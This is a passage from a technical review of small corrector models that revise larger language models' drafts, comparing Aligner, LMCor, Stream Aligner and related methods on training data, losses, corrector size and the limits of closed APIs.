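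The loss has separate weights for the identity pairs and the faulty drafts, both set to 1 by default. With five faulty drafts for each identity pair, a weight of 5 on the identity pairs would give the two groups equal influence, and a weight of 45 would match the mix of drafts from an upstream model that is right 90% of the time. With equal weights, correction raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall equally, by 2.65 and 1.47 points on two test sets, compared with only 0.40 and 0.50 points without identity pairs.

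Planted errors give exact control over the distance between draft and target, but they can be the wrong errors. He, Wang and Luo counted the mistakes in the upstream model's real drafts on one test set. About 60% had a single wrong part, as in the training data, and the rest were more complicated. The single errors were also unevenly spread:

| Part that was wrong | Share of planted errors, before filtering | Share of real single errors | Number before and after correction |
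|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion words | about 25% | 58% | 150 → 138 |
| Thing reviewed | about 25% | 18% | 47 → 41 |
| Category | about 25% | 16% | 42 → 44 |
| Sentiment | about 25% | 8% | 21 → 17 |

Most of the real errors were in opinion words, but only a quarter of the training drafts covered these errors, and the corrector reduced them by just 8%. Category errors rose because the corrector partly repaired some drafts with several errors. Matching the mix of planted errors to the real ones would be an easy improvement, though some kinds of error may be harder to fix.

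Correcting factual errors calls for targets that don't depend on the editor's memory. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt-based correction system that needs no training. The system splits an answer into single claims, retrieves evidence for each, and uses how the evidence supports or contradicts each claim to estimate the probability that it is true. A language model then rewrites the answer, given the doubtful claims and the evidence. The process can repeat, and the system keeps a new version only if a larger share of its claims is supported.

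They used this system to write the targets for VELI5, a dataset of 17,522 examples, 14,017 of them for training. Half the drafts are popular Reddit answers to requests for simple explanations. The other half are deliberately false answers from the language model Mixtral-8x22B. Neither half consists of ordinary chatbot mistakes. The targets can also contain errors. In the paper's example, the share of supported claims rises from 0.42 to 0.93, but one claim in the corrected answer is wrong.

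In the earlier example, an editor could use a medical source to correct a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg. A small corrector trained on that edit without seeing the source or knowing the drug can learn at most that doses in drafts sometimes need changing, so it may replace correct doses with guesses. Training data for factual correction should therefore include the evidence in the input or be limited to facts the corrector can be expected to know.

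### Training away from bad outputs

The usual loss raises the probability of the target text and only indirectly lowers the probability of other texts. A contrastive loss explicitly trains the model to avoid specific texts. Work on a related task shows why this can be useful.

The model in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) receives a problem and its answer and must write the reasoning that connects them. When trained with the usual loss, it tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning is much longer, and some of its reasoning led to a different result. A corrector could similarly learn to ignore the draft if its training pairs match drafts with only loosely related corrections.

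The remedy was to add a second loss:

max(m − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

Here ℓ₊ is the average log-probability per token of reasoning that reaches the right answer, ℓ₋ is the same average for reasoning that doesn't, and m is the target margin between them. If m is 0.5 and the averages are −0.4 and −0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the loss is 0.3. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and no longer widens the gap.

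Training a corrector to avoid the faulty draft could weaken copying in general if the contrast is too strong. In the sink example, the draft and the correction both begin "Rinse the sink first", so these words have almost no effect on the gap. The loss correctly favours "use" over "mix", but it also lowers the probability of "bleach" after "mix" and of every later word in the draft, although most of these words are accurate copies. Failed corrections may be better texts to avoid, because they contain changes the corrector should not make.

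*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, by Yi Liu and colleagues, uses a contrastive loss for a small model that never reads a finished draft. Instead, it helps choose each token from candidates that the upstream model proposes. Its loss is

−log Q(y | x) + α · log Q(y_up | x)

averaged over the data, where Q is the small model, y is a good answer and y_up is an answer from the upstream model. The second part makes the upstream model's usual answers less likely under Q. For preference data, the rejected answer takes the place of y_up. Varying α from 0.00001 to 0.1 had little effect on the results. At the lowest value the second part is almost absent, so these tests provide little evidence that it helps.

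### When the drafts in use are different

Training lowers a corrector's average loss on the drafts in its dataset, but users receive its corrections of the upstream model's drafts, which may have different flaws. Ji and colleagues trained Aligner on answers from models with at most 33 billion parameters, then applied it to GPT-4 and Claude 2. A weak model might tell the user to mix bleach with vinegar, while a more cautious one might refuse to discuss cleaning chemicals. If the training drafts mostly contain dangerous advice, they include few examples of turning a refusal into useful help.

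Liu and colleagues criticise Aligner on these grounds. They trained their own version on preference data, with only rejected answers as drafts, but then used it to correct ordinary samples from the upstream model, many of which were good. They argue that the corrector could not distinguish the good drafts from the bad ones. Most of its win rates were lower than those of the upstream model alone.

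The argument is sound for preference pairs, but it applies less directly to Aligner's own dataset, which includes good answers left unchanged. The mismatch may also be only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues sampled training drafts from the upstream model itself for their tests on instructions and summaries, but a one-billion-parameter corrector still made the Llama model's answers worse, so its small size or the choice of targets probably contributed.

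Welleck and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained one corrector on drafts from GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and another on drafts from a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They then used both to correct the GPT-3 model's wrong answers:

| Problems | GPT-3 alone | Corrector trained on GPT-Neo's drafts | Corrector trained on GPT-3's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed arithmetic | 84.90% | 90.90% | 92.75% |
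| GSM8K | 36.80% | 45.00% | 45.92% |

The corrector trained on a different model's drafts still achieved 76% of the possible gain on the easier problems and 90% on GSM8K. This is encouraging for developers who reuse a corrector, but the test included only wrong answers. It therefore could not show whether a corrector trained on a weak model's drafts is too quick to change a strong model's correct answers.

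Vernikos and colleagues corrected every draft. They trained LMCor on grammar corrections from a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, Google's language model, then applied it to drafts from other versions. It raised the F0.5 score of the 8-billion-parameter version from 48.62 to 61.89. The 540-billion-parameter version's drafts scored 65.37. A corrector that read one draft lowered that score to 63.55, while one that read several lowered it only to 65.16. They suggest that varied drafts keep the corrector from overfitting to one model's drafts. However, a model of LMCor's size scored 59.38 without any drafts, so some of LMCor's robustness may come from relying on the drafts less than an open-ended corrector must.

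The most direct remedy is to train on the upstream model's current drafts and collect new ones when the model changes. The amount of work this takes depends on the kind of pair. Reference targets stay the same, so a developer only needs to generate new drafts. With sampled pairs, the value function also has to score the new answers. Edited drafts take the most work, because each new draft needs a new edit. A developer could reduce that work by editing only a few thousand new drafts and mixing them with the old triples, including enough unchanged good drafts to match how often the new model is right.

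### What a corrector inherits from its editors

The editors' style seems to have affected the length of Aligner's answers, which varied less than the length of the drafts. Across the eleven upstream models, the average length ranged from 26 to 286 before correction and from 66 to 210 after it, in units that the paper doesn't specify. Aligner may have learned a typical length from its training targets as well as how to repair faults.

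The editors' instructions probably also affected what Aligner learned. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner-7B with a method in which GPT-4 critiques and revises its own answers. Aligner improved harmlessness more (26.9% against 15.3%) but helpfulness less (17.5% against 26.6%). This fits the instructions GPT-4 received when editing the training data, which focused on removing harm. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Aligner is also a much smaller model, and it did better than self-critique on both measures when correcting the weaker Alpaca2-7B.

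A corrector can also learn its editors' mistakes. If GPT-4 removes a harmless sentence because it resembles dangerous advice, the corrector trains on that deletion as if it were correct. Using several editors makes such mistakes less consistent, but it also gives the corrector conflicting examples of how much to change. Checking a sample of triples for unnecessary edits before training would show how serious the problem is.

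Training pairs usually don't include the reason for an edit, so the corrector has to infer it from the draft and the correction. Aligner's model editors received a critique of each draft, and Falcon-40B wrote one before each improved answer, but neither project included the critiques in the corrector's training examples.

Some methods include the reasoning behind a correction in the training data. In *DICE* (2025), a small model learns to reason about a large model's output before giving the final answer. The small model writes its own training examples, with help from the large one, because these are easier for it to learn from. The method keeps only reasoning that leads to the right answer, and the remaining examples cover more than 90% of the original training questions. This filter can't detect unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

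Welleck and colleagues instead put the reason for each edit in the corrector's input. If the target adds the keyword "read", the training input includes an instruction to add that word. For toxic text, the feedback names the kind of toxicity that fell most between the draft and the target, such as profanity. This raised the share of required keywords present from 94.58% to 95.88% and lowered toxicity further. However, each new draft also needs feedback when the corrector is used. A simple program can list missing keywords, but feedback on toxicity requires an outside classifier, and their feedback on mathematics came from a large language model that had access to the correct solution.

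## How small can a corrector be before it makes answers worse?

In theory, a corrector can be small because the draft already contains most of the answer. Researchers can test this by training the same small model with and without drafts. But a useful corrector must also improve on the drafts, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models with 1 to 3 billion parameters can do that.

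### The same model with and without drafts

Vernikos and colleagues trained the 250-million-parameter T5-base on four tasks. One version received only the original input, such as a sentence to correct or an article to summarize. The other versions, the LMCor correctors described earlier, also received one or five drafts. XGLM, with 2.9 billion parameters, generated the drafts for English-to-German translation, and PaLM-62B generated those for the other three tasks. Higher scores are better on every measure, and BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference.

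| Task and measure | Upstream model alone | T5-base without drafts | T5-base with one draft | T5-base with five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE-2) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 10.5 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |

Drafts clearly helped with grammar and translation. On the other two tasks, T5-base did slightly worse with one draft than with none. Limited capacity probably didn't cause this, since the model could have ignored the draft.

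These results are weaker evidence about small correctors than they seem, because by these measures T5-base without drafts was already about as good as the upstream model at grammar and better at everything else. The experiment shows that a capable small model can benefit from a larger model's drafts, but not that it can improve answers it couldn't have written itself.

The benefit of drafts also depends on the amount of training data. With only 1,000 grammar examples, LMCor scored about 15 points higher than T5-base without drafts, which fits the theory that a draft leaves the corrector less to learn. But LMCor still scored below PaLM's drafts, so returning them unchanged would have been better. It matched PaLM at about 10,000 examples and beat it only with more. An identity warm-up might have reduced the number of examples needed, but Vernikos and colleagues didn't use one.

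When the grammar experiment was repeated with an 11-billion-parameter T5, the advantage of having drafts fell from 3 points to 0.5. This larger T5 beat PaLM-62B even without drafts, so PaLM's drafts could add little. Drafts therefore help most when a model has little data or capacity, but such a model may also be more likely to spoil good drafts, as LMCor did with 1,000 examples.

### How much of a better draft survives

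Vernikos and colleagues trained the grammar corrector on PaLM-62B's drafts and also tested it on drafts from other versions of PaLM. The full results are:

| Upstream model | Drafts alone | Corrected, one draft | Corrected, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM-62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

PaLM-540B's drafts scored 16.8 points higher than PaLM-8B's. After correction, the difference was 2.2 points with one draft and 3.3 with five. LMCor brought both weak and strong drafts close to its own level. Linear interpolation between the last two rows gives a break-even draft score of about 63 with one draft and 65 with five.

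The earlier formula for good and bad drafts shows the same effect. With a share p of good drafts, a fix rate r and a harm rate h, the share of good answers after correction is

r + (1 − r − h)p

Each extra percentage point of good drafts therefore adds only 1 − r − h points to the result. Welleck and colleagues' GSM8K corrector has an r of 17% and an h of 35%, so each extra point adds about half a point.

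Vernikos and colleagues also varied the worked examples in PaLM-62B's prompt. With three different sets of examples, the drafts scored 59.9, 58.9 and 56.2, and the corrected versions scored 62.5, 62.3 and 62.9 respectively. The researchers present this as robustness, and it does save a developer some work on prompts. But a corrector whose output depends so little on the draft will also lose much of the benefit of a better draft.

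Changing the upstream model can even remove the benefit of using drafts. LMCor raised the ROUGE-2 score of restaurant descriptions by Codex, an OpenAI model, from 34.2 to 44.8, but T5-base scored slightly higher on this task without drafts, at 45.3.

A small corrector can preserve good drafts if it trains on them. Pegasus, a model specialized in summarizing, scored 23.9 on the news summaries, and a corrector trained on its drafts scored 23.8. T5-base, the 250-million-parameter model used as the corrector, had scored only 17.0 on its own, so a corrector can preserve summaries much better than those it can write. The loss on PaLM-540B's drafts may therefore come from training the corrector on weaker drafts.

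Welleck and colleagues also applied a small corrector to much larger models, on arithmetic. The corrector they trained on GPT-Neo's drafts has 1.3 billion parameters, and they used it on two versions of GPT-3, a model with an estimated 175 billion. It corrected only wrong drafts, so its fix rate follows directly from the scores:

| Problems | Upstream model | Right before | Right after | Fix rate |
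|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed arithmetic | GPT-3 | 46.7% | 80.0% | 62% |
| Mixed arithmetic | GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 84.9% | 90.9% | 40% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 | 7.0% | 24.3% | 19% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 36.8% | 45.0% | 13% |

The corrector fixed a smaller share of the stronger model's mistakes on both sets of problems. This supports the suspicion that stronger models leave errors that are harder to fix.

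The scores after correction would have been lower if the corrector had received every draft. On GPT-Neo's own drafts, it changed about 10% of the right answers to wrong ones on mixed arithmetic and 35% on GSM8K. If those rates held for the stronger GPT-3, correcting every draft would lower its accuracy from 84.9% to about 83% on mixed arithmetic and from 36.8% to about 32% on GSM8K. The weaker GPT-3 would still gain a great deal on both, so the same corrector could help one model and harm another.

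### Aligner at three sizes

To score the three versions of Aligner, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 and human annotators compare each corrected answer with its draft. The score is

ω = (N_w − N_l) / (N_w + N_l + N_e) × 100%

where N_w, N_l and N_e are the numbers of comparisons that the correction won, lost and drew. On BeaverTails, the averages over the eleven upstream models were:

| Corrector | Built from | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
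|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner-2B | Gemma | +17.0 | +19.7 |
| Aligner-7B | Llama 2 | +27.6 | +21.2 |
| Aligner-13B | Llama 2 | +22.4 | +24.5 |

All three sizes improved the answers on average, but the effect of size is less clear. The 2-billion-parameter version comes from a different model family, so its lower scores may not be due to its size. The two Llama 2 versions allow a fairer comparison. The larger one did better on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness.

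Ji and colleagues report 231 scores for individual upstream models across three corrector sizes and seven measures, and only six are negative. Four of those come from the 7-billion-parameter corrector, including −6.6 for helpfulness on HarmfulQA when it corrected Llama2-70B-Chat. The 2-billion-parameter corrector has one, −0.5 for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These results show no sign of a minimum size between 2 and 13 billion parameters.

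Individual scores are fairly imprecise. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each used 700 questions, so if draws are rare, chance can move a score by about 7 points in either direction. The instructions to GPT-4, the judge, also discouraged draws, even when the corrector had changed only a word or two.

Aligner-2B also improved the answers of a much stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate rose from 55.0% to 58.3%. This rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for judges' preference for longer answers.

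### Small correctors that lowered quality

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, by Liu and colleagues, reports much worse results for correctors of a similar size. They trained Aligner-style correctors as baselines for their own method, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The correctors revised drafts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

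For instructions and summaries, they tested two versions of each upstream model. The warmed-up version had learned from a few thousand examples how to take part in a conversation and end an answer. The fine-tuned version had trained on the task's full dataset. They also fine-tuned each small model to answer without drafts, which allows the same comparison as in LMCor. The table gives length-controlled win rates with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge:

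| Upstream model | Task | Upstream alone | Small model without drafts | Upstream with corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, warmed up | Instructions | 5.06% | 1.77% | 2.34% |
| Llama 8B, warmed up | Summaries | 60.71% | 37.18% | 44.37% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Summaries | 64.12% | 37.18% | 40.60% |
| Qwen 14B, warmed up | Instructions | 10.42% | 8.88% | 8.08% |
| Qwen 14B, warmed up | Summaries | 53.11% | 48.36% | 53.85% |
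| Qwen 14B, fine-tuned | Summaries | 58.64% | 48.36% | 61.82% |

The win rates for the two tasks aren't comparable because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers for the instructions, while the reference summaries came with the dataset.

The Llama rows help explain why LMCor looked so much better. In all three, drafts improved the small model, just as they did for T5-base on grammar. But T5-base was already about as good as its upstream model, whereas the 1-billion-parameter Llama was much weaker than the 8-billion-parameter one. On summaries by the warmed-up model, drafts closed only about a third of that gap, so the corrector's answers were still worse than the drafts it started from.

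The losses were larger when the upstream model was stronger. Liu and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This raised its win rate for helpfulness from 57.7% to 69.9%. After correction, the original model scored 47.8% and the DPO-trained version scored 52.1%, so only about a third of the improvement remained, compared with about a ninth for the Qwen models.

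Across all the tasks, with GPT-4 as a second judge, the 1-billion-parameter corrector lowered the length-controlled win rate in all 16 comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter corrector lowered it in 12 and raised it in 4, mostly by less than a point. This suggests a minimum size above 1 billion parameters, but the two correctors also differ in model family and in the upstream model they corrected.

Liu and colleagues partly blame the correctors' size. The corrector writes the final answer using only its own parameters, and they report that small correctors tended to repeat themselves and struggled with long contexts. For the preference data, they also blame the mismatch between the drafts used in training and real drafts.

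The training data may matter just as much. Unlike Aligner's, the data Liu and colleagues used contained no edited drafts. The targets were the datasets' own answers or the preferred ones, so the correctors learned mostly to replace a draft with a different answer rather than copy it.

The appendix mentions a warm-up of the corrector on about 10,000 examples but doesn't specify whether the targets were copies of the drafts, so this may have been an identity warm-up. Even if it was, the corrector then trained on more than 100,000 examples of replacing the draft.

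The results therefore show that a 1-billion-parameter corrector can do serious damage when its training does little to encourage copying, but they don't establish that 1 billion parameters are too few. Training the same model on edited drafts, with some good ones left unchanged, would help show whether the damage came from its size or its training. Measuring how much of each draft the corrector kept would also help. If it rewrote nearly everything, its scores mostly reflect how well it writes its own answers.

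### Does a larger corrector help?

*Stream Aligner* tested much larger correctors on mathematics. Its corrector revises one sentence at a time, and the upstream model then continues from the revised text. On *Stream Aligner*'s 700 test questions, the gains in accuracy were:

| Upstream model | Corrector | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2 billion parameters | 6.1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion parameters | 11.3% |
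| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8 billion parameters | 3.5% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion parameters, 15 rounds | 3.6% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion parameters, 20 rounds | 4.1% |

If the gains are in percentage points, the difference between 3.5% and 3.6% is about one question. Making the corrector nearly nine times larger therefore barely helped, and five more rounds of correction added only about three or four right answers. But going from 2 to 8 billion parameters nearly doubled the gain for the smaller upstream model, though it took about twice as long. A corrector with only half a billion parameters also improved that model.

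Eight billion parameters may not be enough for every corrector. In this arrangement, the upstream model keeps solving the problem after each correction, so the corrector may need only to redirect it, whereas an Aligner-style corrector has to produce the final answer alone. The researchers also trained Aligner-style correctors of several sizes for Llama3-70B-Instruct, and one with 70 billion parameters performed about as well as a sentence-by-sentence corrector with 2 billion. Size may matter much more for a corrector that sees only finished answers to mathematics problems.

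A corrector larger than the upstream model can do worse revising a draft than answering alone. *Speculative Correction* (Chen, Wu and Kawaguchi, 2026) tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA2.1-mini and the larger LLaDA2.1-flash. The smaller model wrote a full draft and the larger one revised it, without any training for this task. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 70.3% alone and 75.2% after revision, but the larger model scored 84.8% alone. Errors in the draft held the larger model back. The arrangement did achieve its purpose, which was to answer faster.

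Chen and colleagues also had the larger model revise its own hurried drafts on GSM8K. It fixed 248 of about 360 wrong answers and made only one right answer wrong. When the same model revised the smaller model's drafts on harder problems from MATH, it fixed only 14 of 364 wrong answers and made 3 right ones wrong. Its fix rate fell from 69% to 4%, so a corrector's size tells us little unless we also know what it has to correct. The source of the drafts and the difficulty of the problems both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

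### Which errors need a larger corrector?

The averages for Aligner hide a clearer pattern in the scores for GPT-4, one of the strongest upstream models in that study. These are the scores that Ji and colleagues report for GPT-4's answers after correction:

| Measure | Aligner-2B | Aligner-7B | Aligner-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (BeaverTails) | +28.6 | +25.8 | +25.1 |
| Helpfulness (BeaverTails) | +8.0 | +18.6 | +33.9 |
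| Reasoning (DialogSum) | +2.3 | +6.2 | +9.7 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

A larger corrector made GPT-4's answers considerably more helpful but no safer. This fits the earlier distinction between errors that are visible in the draft and errors that require knowledge to fix. A small corrector can recognise an unsafe answer and replace or soften it, but adding useful advice to a cautious answer requires knowing what to advise.

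A small corrector also made larger models' text less toxic. Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters, to correct toxic continuations of a prompt. They then applied it to every output of larger models, including GPT-3, which is more than 200 times its size. Their measure appears to be the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. It fell from 18.2% to 2.5% for GPT-3, and from 27.5% to 2.3% for the version trained to follow instructions. These figures don't show how much of GPT-3's original text survived.

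Reasoning is a harder case. On MATH, Aligner-2B improved GPT-4's results by 0.12% and Llama2-7B-Chat's by 9.62%. Aligner-7B improved them by 0.11% and 12.83%, respectively. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Aligner-2B improved GPT-4's results by 0.75%, or about one extra problem. Ji and colleagues suggest that Aligner often copies drafts on unfamiliar tasks. That would explain why it didn't make answers worse here, but a corrector that mostly copies is of little use.

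The results for truthfulness are similar. On TruthfulQA, Aligner's average scores across all eleven upstream models were only 4.5, 4.0 and 6.0, from the smallest corrector to the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. For GPT-4, every size scored slightly below zero. Those losses are too small to be meaningful, but they give no reason to expect a small corrector to make a strong model more truthful.

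Small models can also fail when a tool finds the errors for them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model uses a tool to check the web links in its own answers, then replaces the dead ones. With GPT-5-nano, a small model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5-nano called the tool but often proposed the same dead links again, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. The researchers attribute this to its weaker ability to use tools. Neither model had been trained as a corrector, so the result is only indirect evidence about how small a trained corrector can be.

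How well the small model does the task without drafts is a better guide to whether it will improve them than the ratio between the two models' sizes alone. GPT-2 Large cleaned up text from a model more than 200 times its size, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama worsened summaries from a model only eight times larger. A small model that performs nearly as well as the upstream model, as T5-base did on grammar, can usually rewrite drafts without making them worse, but a much weaker one has to copy most of the draft and change only the kinds of error it can recognise and repair.

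The evidence therefore has an important gap. A search found no tests of trained small correctors on leading models from 2025 or 2026, though it wasn't exhaustive. Liu and colleagues published their comparison in 2025, but their upstream models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. The strongest models that Ji and colleagues corrected were versions of GPT-4. Newer models presumably make fewer of the obvious mistakes that small correctors fix best, and produce more good drafts that a corrector could spoil. A corrector that improved GPT-4's answers could therefore make a newer model's answers worse.

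## What has to be decided when the draft comes from a closed API such as GPT-4?

A developer who queries a closed model gets back little besides text. The provider keeps the parameters, so the developer can't inspect the model's internal vectors or calculate how likely it was to give a different answer. A corrector that reads only the question and the draft still works. Other designs need more than text, and some providers now restrict what they return.

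### What the API returns

Some APIs return token probabilities. OpenAI's can return them for up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but not with every model or setting. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported getting probabilities from both models with reasoning turned off, but an empty list when the answer also had to follow a fixed data format. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support the feature. Both posts are about the GPT-5 series, so a developer has to test newer models.

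Where probabilities are available, even a short list would help with errors like the 50 mg dose in the earlier example.

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and providers often withhold this reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns it encrypted, and its *Preserved thinking* explains that this is meant to stop others from training models on it. When the reasoning is withheld, a corrector for a mathematics answer receives only the steps included in the answer itself.

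### Where to intervene

Correcting a whole answer takes one request to the upstream model and needs only the text it returns. Correcting an answer before the draft is finished can prevent a mistake from spreading through the rest of it, but requires more control over the upstream model.

*Stream Aligner* corrects one sentence at a time:

1. The software starts with an empty prefix.
2. The upstream model reads the question and the prefix and writes the next sentence.
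3. The corrector reads the question, the prefix and the new sentence, and writes a corrected sentence.
4. The software adds the corrected sentence to the prefix and returns to step 2. It stops when the corrector returns nothing or the prefix reaches a maximum length.

The final prefix is the answer. If the upstream model writes "Mix bleach with vinegar" and the corrector changes this to "Use bleach without any vinegar", the upstream model continues from the safe version and is less likely to explain how long to leave the mixture in the sink.

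Training uses the same loss as Aligner, with the prefix added to the input. Open models wrote the original sentences, and three stronger models, including GPT-4, revised them following the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good". With a 2-billion-parameter corrector, Llama2-70B-Chat's scores rose by up to 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness. After a certain number of correction rounds, helpfulness fell because the answers became too long, so the developer must also choose when to stop.

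In sentence-level correction, the upstream model has to continue from text that the corrector has changed. This is easy with an open model, and all the upstream models in these experiments were open. It is harder with Anthropic's current models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, supplying the beginning of the model's answer in a request, known as prefilling, returns an error. Prefilling can also fail with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Rules vary between providers and model versions, so a developer should test whether the upstream model can continue from edited text before training a sentence-level corrector.

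As a partial workaround, a developer could send the corrected text back as the model's previous turn, followed by a new user message asking the model to go on. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends this method for continuing an answer that was cut off. However, the model would be starting a new turn, and might repeat or comment on the text instead of continuing it. The *Stream Aligner* experiments did not test this workaround.

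In one tested variant, the corrector writes the rest of the answer itself. This variant reached 80% of its highest helpfulness score after a single round. Fewer rounds mean fewer requests to continue from edited text, but the small model has to write more of the answer.

The Residual Alignment Model intervenes at every token. Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*. It multiplies the probabilities of the upstream model, P_M, by those of a small model, Q:

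P(y | x) = P_M(y | x) · Q(y | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the products over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. There are far too many answers to compute it, so the method works one token at a time:

1. **Propose.** The upstream model draws several candidates for the next token from among its most likely ones.
2. **Align.** The small model weights each candidate by the probability that it gives to that token.
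3. **Reduce.** The software divides the weights by their sum and uses the results as probabilities to pick one candidate. Both models add this token to their input and the process repeats.

Suppose the answer so far is "Rinse the sink first". The upstream model gives "mix" a probability of 0.6, "use" 0.3 and "apply" 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03. Dividing each product by their sum gives 22% for "mix", 67% for "use" and 11% for "apply". The procedure approximates these figures without multiplying by the upstream model's probability, P_M, because that model already proposes its more likely tokens more often.

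The token-by-token version is not in general equivalent to the formula for whole answers, although Liu and colleagues present it that way. Suppose two models each give the first tokens A and B a probability of one half. After A, both give the same second token a probability of one. After B, both give the same two tokens a probability of one half each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each whole answer gives a total of 0.25 for answers beginning with A and 0.125 for those beginning with B, so the formula picks A two thirds of the time. The token-by-token procedure picks A half the time, because it doesn't take later tokens into account.

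In practice, the method still raised the win rate for summaries by the warmed-up 8-billion-parameter Llama from 60.7% to 65.1%, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama as the small model. An Aligner-style corrector of the same size had lowered the win rate. One likely reason for the difference is that the small model can only choose among tokens that the larger one proposes, which limits the damage it can do. This restriction also prevents the small model from adding a warning that the upstream model would never write.

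A closed API makes this design impractical. The two models must share a vocabulary, and even Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that providers of closed models often don't disclose their vocabularies or offer a matching small model. The API would also have to continue from each chosen token, which could take 400 requests for a 400-token answer. For most closed models, the small model can therefore only correct finished text.

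### One corrector for all models or one for each

Aligner's training drafts all came from open models, so its results on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 show how well a corrector transfers to models it hasn't seen. Six of the eleven upstream models that Ji and colleagues tested had also written training drafts. Grouping Aligner-7B's scores on BeaverTails accordingly gives these averages:

| Upstream models | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
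|---|---|---|
| Six that wrote training drafts | +31.7 | +25.5 |
| Three closed models | +28.8 | +21.8 |
| Two other open models | +13.6 | +7.2 |

The closed models gained nearly as much as the familiar ones. The two other open models gained less, but both had already received safety training, so they may have had less room to improve. The closed models' average depends heavily on Claude 2, whose helpfulness score rose by 58.4. Without it, the average gain in helpfulness would be 14.0. A corrector trained on GPT-4's drafts would have been a better comparison, but the study didn't include one.

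Collecting drafts from a closed model is fairly cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so 50,000 drafts of 400 tokens would cost about $400, plus the cost of the questions and any reasoning. Paying people to edit the drafts costs much more. Ji and colleagues paid annotators an estimated $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. At those rates and five minutes per draft, 50,000 edits would cost about $33,000 to $38,000.

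It therefore makes sense to start with a general corrector and test it on drafts from the closed model. If the corrector spoils too many good drafts, the developer can pay for edits to the closed model's drafts.

### One draft or several

Sampling several drafts can partly make up for missing token probabilities. If an upstream model writes the right dose 55% of the time and the same wrong dose 45% of the time, the right one will appear in at least three of five drafts 59% of the time, which is only a little better than using a single draft. The probabilities would identify the more likely dose every time. Extra drafts help more when the upstream model is usually right or makes a different mistake each time.

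Five drafts cost about five times as much as one, though the API can generate them in parallel. The developer may also have little control over how much the drafts vary. In its guide for Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and similar settings, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens.

A simpler way to use several drafts is best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring method picks the best of N answers. Ji and colleagues compared this with Aligner's corrections on eight open models. On BeaverTails, Aligner beat the best of five answers by an average of 12.0 points for helpfulness and 13.1 for harmlessness, and the best of ten by 12.3 and 14.5. Aligner's lead should shrink when there are more answers to choose from, but it grew slightly, so the scoring method may not have been good at finding the best one. The result favours correction over this scoring method,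 but a better one might do well with a strong closed model.

For a first version, one draft is usually enough. LMCor's small or absent gains from extra drafts on several tasks also point that way.

### Base model, context and instructions

The corrector can use any vocabulary, because the API returns ordinary text, which the corrector's own tokenizer divides into tokens. The two models may divide the same text differently, which affects length limits and copying. An unusual name might be two tokens for the upstream model and five for the corrector, which then has five chances to miscopy it. The API's token counts can also change when the upstream model does. For example, the tokenizer in Claude Haiku 5.5 produces more tokens from the same text than the one in Haiku 4.5. A developer should therefore measure drafts with the corrector's tokenizer rather than rely on the API's count.

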